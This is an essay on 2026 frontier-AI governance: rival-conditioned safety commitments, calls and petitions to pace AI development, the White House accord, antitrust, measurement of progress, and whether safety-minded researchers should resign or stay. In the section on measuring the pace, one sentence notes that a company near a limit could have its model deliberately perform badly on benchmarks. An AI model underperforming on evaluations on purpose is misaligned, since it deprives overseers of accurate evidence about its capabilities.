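OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added conditions about rivals to their policies before Anthropic rewrote its own. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since the measures would protect society only if everyone relevant used them.

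| Policy | If a rival goes ahead without safeguards | What the company must establish first | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | It keeps its own plan but need not meet its industry-wide recommendations | Nothing | Its reasoning, in a risk report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may weaken its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | That the rival has really done this, and that weakening them adds little risk | That it is making the change |
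| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | It may not adopt the measures | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The important difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's promises is what they require when the company doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which is most of the time. OpenAI keeps its stronger safeguards until it confirms that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's extra commitments don't begin until it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they are.

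OpenAI's clause is better in this respect, but its requirement to keep stricter safeguards than the most careless developer is weak, because slightly stricter ones would satisfy it. OpenAI also judges for itself whether the conditions are met.

### From a call to a petition

On 4 June 2026, just over three months after dropping its own promise, Anthropic called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development. According to CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, the company thought a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced laboratories to agree, along with rules for what would start and end it and who would oversee it. A single company could pause more easily, but Anthropic expected this would mainly change who was in the lead. It promised to study the problem and hold talks with governments, researchers and other companies.

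Anthropic had asked for the option to pause, but some readers took this as a call to stop at once. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes it as an appeal to laboratories to slow down or pause, and notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share offering only days before. Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down* reports that Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said the company wanted people to discuss an option it didn't plan to take, and that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused it of asking the government to save people from Anthropic itself. Neither criticism shows that a joint mechanism would be a bad idea. But Anthropic didn't publish an agreement it was willing to sign, which could have answered Marcus.

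In late July, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,100 people signed within about a day, including Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research.

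Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the petition. According to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the world might eventually have to control the speed of AI progress, and that it hoped to join work led by the American government on ways to do so. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed the petition the same day, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising control was itself more dangerous.

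The signatories did not promise to do anything. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* stresses that they weren't calling for a pause, or even for slower work on existing models. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi praises this wording because people could sign even if they doubted that the time to act had come. The wording probably explains why so many senior people signed and why their companies could endorse the statement without changing anything.

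The petition may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. People are more willing to join an assurance contract if they expect enough others to join, and after July each company knew that senior researchers at the others wanted the option of slowing down. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved.

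### The autumn essays and the White House accord

Amodei's essay of 12 September set out three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and speed limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the evaluators, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei. Hassabis had already proposed, in July, an American-led international body that could slow the whole industry if necessary. But none of the four promised to slow down if the other three did.

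Leaders in Washington were less receptive. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed. But members of both parties in Congress introduced the Frontier Act in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a permanent ban on superintelligence.

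On 29 September the White House obtained a voluntary accord instead. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed that companies should have four layers of protection: internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the head of Microsoft attended but didn't sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document doesn't specify a common auditor or a single method of testing.

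Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a fair summary, since the terms set no limit on speed. The way the companies signed is more encouraging, because five fierce competitors and their main chip supplier accepted the same text on the same day, so nobody had to go first. A government that wanted an agreement on pace could bring them together in the same way.

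Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, asked Congress for much stricter rules. According to Freedom Bunker, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Besides the independent tests he had already called for, Amodei wants safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) described his proposal as more detailed than those from OpenAI, Google and others, but reported that AI safety experts thought it would not stop the most dangerous advances. The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei wrote a lot about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who could shut it down.

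| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it commits the signatories to | What they had done by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic's call for a joint way to pause | Studying the idea and holding talks | No company had agreed to such a mechanism |
| July | Employees' petition | Nothing | Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed it |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, and then at OpenAI | Evaluators had some access, but less than employees |
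| 29 September | White House accord | Four layers of checks at six companies | They had no common auditor or test |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic's own delay and 14-day rule | Both were in force, by Anthropic's account |
| 30 November | OpenAI's statement on human control | No new delay | Nothing further |

None of these promises is an assurance contract, because no company has committed in writing to slow down by a stated amount once named rivals agree to do the same.

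It isn't clear that Amodei would accept even a pause that everyone joined. He gives three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If all the relevant parties stopped, only the first reason would disappear. thezvi wants him to say whether he would then favour an indefinite pause, and presumes that he wouldn't. If so, Amodei's willingness to slow down depends on his rivals, but he would oppose stopping even if they stopped too.

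### Checking that rivals have stopped

Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared a joint pause to nuclear arms control, but thought it would be harder to enforce because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Amodei's main answer is to embed evaluators in AI companies, and he points out that bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

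Such evaluators could check an agreement between companies if the companies gave them enough access and applied the same standards. They would make Anthropic's appendix more meaningful, because the company could then get the evidence about competitors that it says it often lacks. But they can't check a developer that refuses to admit them. The waiting period that Amodei wants in law would be as hard to check as Anthropic's own 14-day rule.

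### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they supply, and an agreement to delay releasing models could look like such a restriction. A good motive may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code tells members to put public safety first. The society had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that Congress had chosen competition, and that the society could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

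A promise to stop if rivals also stop is legally riskier than a decision to stop alone, which involves no agreement with anyone. A company that publicly offers to stop if its two main rivals do might be inviting them to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over invitations to raise prices even when nobody accepted them. The concern may be exaggerated, since courts allow many joint safety standards, but a company's lawyers are likely to be cautious.

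A government can remove most of the difficulty. Companies are free to lobby together for a law that limits them all, as the July petition and Amodei's second essay in effect do. The Defense Production Act also allows the president to protect voluntary agreements between competitors from antitrust claims, as the government did for medical supplies during Covid-19. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need this kind of help.

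There are good reasons not to exempt AI companies from competition law altogether. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI companies could likewise agree on a standard that is easy to meet and present it as a safety measure, and a company that wanted to be more careful would then have less reason to exceed it.

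### Chinese developers

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and Amodei leaves coordination with China until last. He welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but he also wants to keep restricting China's access to chips.

An American agreement can start without China if the delay it causes is shorter than the American lead, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to 12 months. If researchers keep using the old model during a waiting period of *w* days, and the new model would make research *k* times as fast, the next model arrives *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days later than it would have without the wait. A 90-day wait therefore delays the next model by 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, and by 60 days if it makes research three times as fast.

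One 60-day delay fits comfortably within the American lead, but four would total about eight months and might use it all up. So American companies could probably begin to slow down without China, but could not keep doing so over many generations of models unless Chinese developers slowed down too. Chinese developers might slow somewhat anyway, because laboratories that learn from the leaders' models would have less to learn from. thezvi thinks China is further from being able to advance the frontier than Amodei suggests, in which case American companies have more time.

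### Measuring the pace

A speed limit also requires a way to measure speed, and Anthropic has struggled to define one even for its own use. In February it set the threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether that meant improvements in models or in researchers' productivity, so in April it specified models. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold increase, then doubling the rate means an 81-fold increase. In July the company revised the threshold again to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

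Computing power is easier to count, but it may be the wrong thing to limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a rule that used the same threshold as California's law on frontier AI could miss them. Amodei's earlier proposal to require tests above a certain amount of computing power has the same problem. Better algorithms also make cheating easier, because a developer who has them can train a dangerous model in a smaller data centre. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so limiting how much of it a company devotes to research might do more than limiting each training run.

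Measuring models directly has other drawbacks. Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, and a company close to a limit would have reason to let its model do badly on them. OpenAI's proposed measure, how well a model predicts text, relies on the company's private code. A waiting period requires somebody to decide which models advance the frontier and so have to wait, though the length of the wait is easy to check. A company could also avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as an advance.

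### The Paris Call

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

The Paris Call requires so little that nobody needed the protection of an assurance contract to sign it. Its promises about testing and sharing alerts don't limit how fast anyone builds. The testing promise is weak because a signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The promise to share alerts is more useful because it would give companies some of the information about each other that Anthropic says it often lacks, and it raises few problems under competition law.

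The Paris Call's list of signatories is a bigger weakness than its wording. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. If OpenAI and Anthropic based an agreement to slow down on the Paris Call, it would exclude Google, which took first place on a leading index of AI models less than two weeks before the signing.

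## Whether individual researchers should leave or stay

A researcher at a frontier developer can refuse to build foundation models without waiting for competitors to agree to stop, but her resignation is unlikely to stop the model she was working on, because someone else can continue her work. Her resignation may also inform the public or change what colleagues and rivals regard as normal, and hiring a replacement doesn't undo either effect.

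### What a resignation can change

Losing one person's skill usually slows a company only a little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 researchers contribute equally to pretraining and that replacing one takes three months. If one leaves, the company loses 3/200 of a month of the team's work, or about half a day. If 50 leave together and the company needs a year to replace them, because so few other people can do the job, it loses three months of the team's work.

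A single researcher's departure slows a company more if nobody else there can do the same work. Such researchers may become rarer as AI takes over more of the research, so one who hopes to slow a company down will probably have more effect by leaving now than later.

Safety staff have a reason to stay, because the company would lose their skill if they left. If a tester resigns, the company may still release its model on the same date as planned, but with weaker testing. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI then disbanded the team but said others would take over its work (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). The team had been struggling before they left, though. Leike wrote that it had been "sailing against the wind" and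 sometimes couldn't get enough computing power (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*). If a company wasn't letting a safety researcher do much, it loses less when she quits.

A researcher who resigns informs the public best when they know something outsiders don't, are free to say it, and gain nothing by being believed. Capability researchers know how fast models are improving, and safety researchers know what tests of those models found. This knowledge goes out of date after they leave, while researchers who stay keep learning.

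Leaving can change what others consider normal, though this effect is the hardest to observe. A resignation may prompt colleagues to reconsider their own jobs. But if everyone who is worried leaves, those who remain may find it easier to carry on. Capability researchers probably influence these norms more than safety researchers do, because people expect safety researchers to be worried.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

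Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos early in 1944. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using it. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up on building one, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Joseph Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project did not stop the work. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. His departure also didn't inform or influence anyone at the time. Security officials suspected him of spying and let him leave on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why, so he told them he was worried about his wife in Poland.

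Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he expected Germany to build an atomic bomb, and he left when that forecast turned out to be wrong. He later recalled that some of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they feared for their careers. An AI researcher who took a job because of what a rival might do could check from time to time whether the rival still seems likely to do it.

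Speaking up from inside didn't stop the bomb either. In July 1945 about 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition against using it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but the petition apparently never reached President Truman. Rotblat had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought Soviet and Western scientists together to discuss arms control. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Leaving the project gave him unusual authority, but he earned the prize with decades of work afterwards.

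### Coxon, Benton and Robinson

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a thread on X, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He asked other researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

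A former Anthropic researcher at first meant only to leave. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. That reason is about integrity or complicity, and it doesn't depend on whether Anthropic slowed down as a result. Only his later decision to speak publicly needs to be judged by its effects.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted this in his favour because nobody could say he stood to profit from the company, but he still has equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared it would have to cut corners later. He rejects the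 label of whistleblower because he gave away no secrets. He told the public that researchers and executives were more frightened in private than they sounded in the press.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes the dilemma of safety researchers he knows. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they "risk participating in enormous harm themselves". He himself complained that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. At METR he can still use his knowledge of AI safety without working for a company in the AI race. The move will do little good if companies refuse to give METR access.

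David Robinson left OpenAI around the start of October after three and a half years. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him as writing that the company "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wants AI companies to learn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

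Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but the company moved so fast that this was next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It had just cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did badly in safety testing. The staff who ran those tests had stayed, and their work appears to have changed what the company released. Robinson's criticism could still be right, because a company can stop one bad model and still be too careless in general.

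### Bengio's appeal and the people who stay

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published a letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", telling those who truly prioritise safety to leave the frontier companies. He asked them to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to be "part of an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink". He presented LawZero and organisations like it as an alternative, writing that they lack time "and people like you".

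He passes no judgement on people who stay. He grants, as the main reason for staying, that insiders have far more information and resources than the public to change things for the better. But he argues that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough. That may be true, but the race might be no slower or safer without those efforts.

His argument is more persuasive for people in pretraining. If they accept his view of the danger, their everyday work adds to it, and at LawZero they could use similar skills on a design meant to be safe. But the letter addresses people who prioritise safety, many of whom work on testing and oversight. If those people leave and the pretraining teams don't, the companies will work just as fast but less carefully.

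Several senior employees agreed with much of Coxon's warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He wrote that Anthropic is "trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that the most senior staff are the most concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for "extreme caution" and written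 that no laboratory could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer (Financial Express, 2026).

Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. It seems strange to put the chance of extinction at one in ten and stay in the job. The best defence is that a safety researcher's resignation wouldn't lower the risk. If Hubinger's job is to find out whether models are dangerous, a higher risk makes the job more important. A pretraining researcher who gives the same estimate can't use this defence, and has to argue that a more careful company should win.

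Some people have joined AI developers for the sake of safety. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, announced that he was leaving a foundation that funds AI safety to help design Claude's character. Few outsiders get to shape how a frontier model behaves, so working inside a developer matters most for this sort of work.

Coxon described a less considered reason for staying when he told Time, in a remark Bengio quotes, that there was an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. People who are resigned don't use the access that is supposed to justify staying.

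### Did Coxon cause the calls for a slowdown?

Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, and other executives quickly endorsed it. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, calls Coxon's resignation the "latest trigger". *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, in the Hindustan Times, says Coxon "lit a match" to a pile of worrying developments that had not caught the world's attention on their own.

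The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reports that Amodei gave two other causes, AI's ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months". Earlier events that Coxon can't have caused support his account. In June, Anthropic called for a joint way to pause, and in July Amodei signed the employees' petition. Late that month, Altman said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

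Still, Amodei's word doesn't settle the matter, because an executive whose employee had just embarrassed him would have reason to name other causes. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and that Coxon had been criticising the industry's speed, not Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* But Coxon's post had said that neither company was acting responsibly.

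Coxon's resignation post reached a far larger audience than the two others compared in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's 2024 post had 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, had about a million in its first 48 hours. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

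All three gave broadly similar warnings, so the difference in reach must come largely from something other than their content. Lichtenberg points out that public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, and that by September 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so 100 million views don't make Coxon more credible than Leike.

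While still working at Anthropic, Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of what Coxon said, which made it hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Their confirmation would have carried less weight if they had resigned a year earlier.

The clearest evidence that a resignation directly influenced a colleague comes from Benton, who had intended to write about his departure at some point and says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. Coxon took note when Daniel Kokotajlo and other safety staff left OpenAI, but he stayed in pretraining long afterwards. A friend who argued that pretraining could be dangerous for the world didn't persuade him to move either. Departures seem to affect the people who remain, but the effect may take years.

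Coxon probably made politicians and the public more receptive to Amodei's essay and may have hastened its publication. He is much less likely to have given Amodei the idea. A draft from August would show that Amodei had already planned the essay, while one begun on 9 September would suggest that Coxon had more influence.

A researcher who resigns publicly can't count on a similar response. Robinson was more senior in safety work and had more specific complaints, but he called his announcement "something of a cliché", and OpenAI answered it with a statement.

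### How many would refuse

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers would refuse some kinds of work, although the best figures are about weapons. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% of those contacted responded, 524 in all. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Among opponents of the weapons work, roughly three-quarters said they would avoid it if their own organisation took it on, and about four in ten said they would resign or threaten to.

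These survey answers probably overstate how many researchers would leave. Ticking a box about resigning is easy, threatening to resign is easier than doing it, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. Far fewer people resigned from Google over Project Maven than signed the protest against it. The survey is also seven years old, and many respondents were academics who didn't depend on an AI company for their income.

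It also doesn't show how many researchers would refuse to pretrain a frontier model. Researchers can see the danger in such models and keep building them. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked specifically about people losing control of advanced AI, the typical researcher said 10%.

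People who resign often object to a particular company decision rather than to building foundation models at all. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026), and Caitlin Kalinowski left amid the company's deal with the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo. Employees can more easily tell when a company has crossed a line on advertising or weapons than when its next general-purpose model has become too dangerous.

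### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation goes wrong, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He noticed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would also have complained most effectively. When parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, for instance, the state schools lose the parents most likely to demand improvements. Anthropic could lose its most effective internal critics in the same way if safety-minded researchers follow Bengio's advice one at a time.

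Managers are more likely to listen to a researcher's complaint if they think the researcher may leave. But if leaving is too easy, researchers may go without complaining first.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and Fortune (2025) attributes his return to pressure from employees and investors. The threat worked because nearly the whole company joined it and everyone had a job to go to. But the staff wanted him back, many had a financial interest in the company's success, and the investors were on their side. Employees who demanded a stop to a profitable training run would be opposing the investors.

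The July 2026 petition had enough signatories to exert collective pressure, but they did not threaten to leave. If most of the pretraining staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had instead signed an assurance contract, pledging not to start another large run until outside evaluators had examined the plans, no company could have replaced its staff by hiring from the other two. In the invented example above, 50 people leaving together delayed the company by three months. If the same 50 had left one by one, and each had been replaced in three months, the delay would have been about three weeks.

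Nobody has tried a pledge like this, and it might fail. Executives could promote the people who didn't sign, and AI could do some of the missing work. Meta or a Chinese laboratory might gain ground during a long stoppage. A stoppage would also do harm if it delayed safety work along with the training run, so the pledge should cover pretraining but not testing.

Hirschman saw that leaving an organisation doesn't always free a person from what it produces. A parent who takes a child out of a bad school still lives among the people it educates, and a researcher who leaves Anthropic still lives in a world with its models. Both have reason to complain whether they stay or leave. Rotblat complained for half a century after he left, and Coxon began at once.

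He also described a trap for people who stay to prevent something worse. As the organisation becomes more dangerous, they become more convinced that they are needed there, so leaving gets harder the longer they wait. A safety researcher can guard against this by writing down in advance what would make her resign, such as a release that ignores a failed test, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

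### When each choice is better supported

A capability researcher has the best case for leaving if she believes the model she is working on should not exist. Leaving ends her part in building it, even if the model is delayed by only half a day. Her case is stronger if she can move to an evaluator or a safer project, and weaker if she is one of the few people in pretraining whom executives listen to about slowing down and can point to times when they did.

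A safety researcher has a good case for staying while her work can change what the company does. She should be able to name a release her team delayed or a safeguard that exists because of her team, and be free to say in public what Hubinger and Marks said. If managers overrule her repeatedly, or her tests mainly help the company launch on schedule, she would probably do more good at METR or a government institute. If she is sure a reckless person would replace her, she has a reason to stay longer, but she should ask colleagues with no stake in her decision whether they agree.

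Resigning publicly makes most sense for someone who knows something the public doesn't and can say it without breaking the law or helping others to build dangerous models. A researcher with nothing new to say can still leave quietly for reasons of integrity, but shouldn't expect it to slow anyone down. If many of her colleagues share her objection, she should find out how many would refuse with her before resigning, since organising them will be harder once she has left and she can still resign alone if they won't join her.
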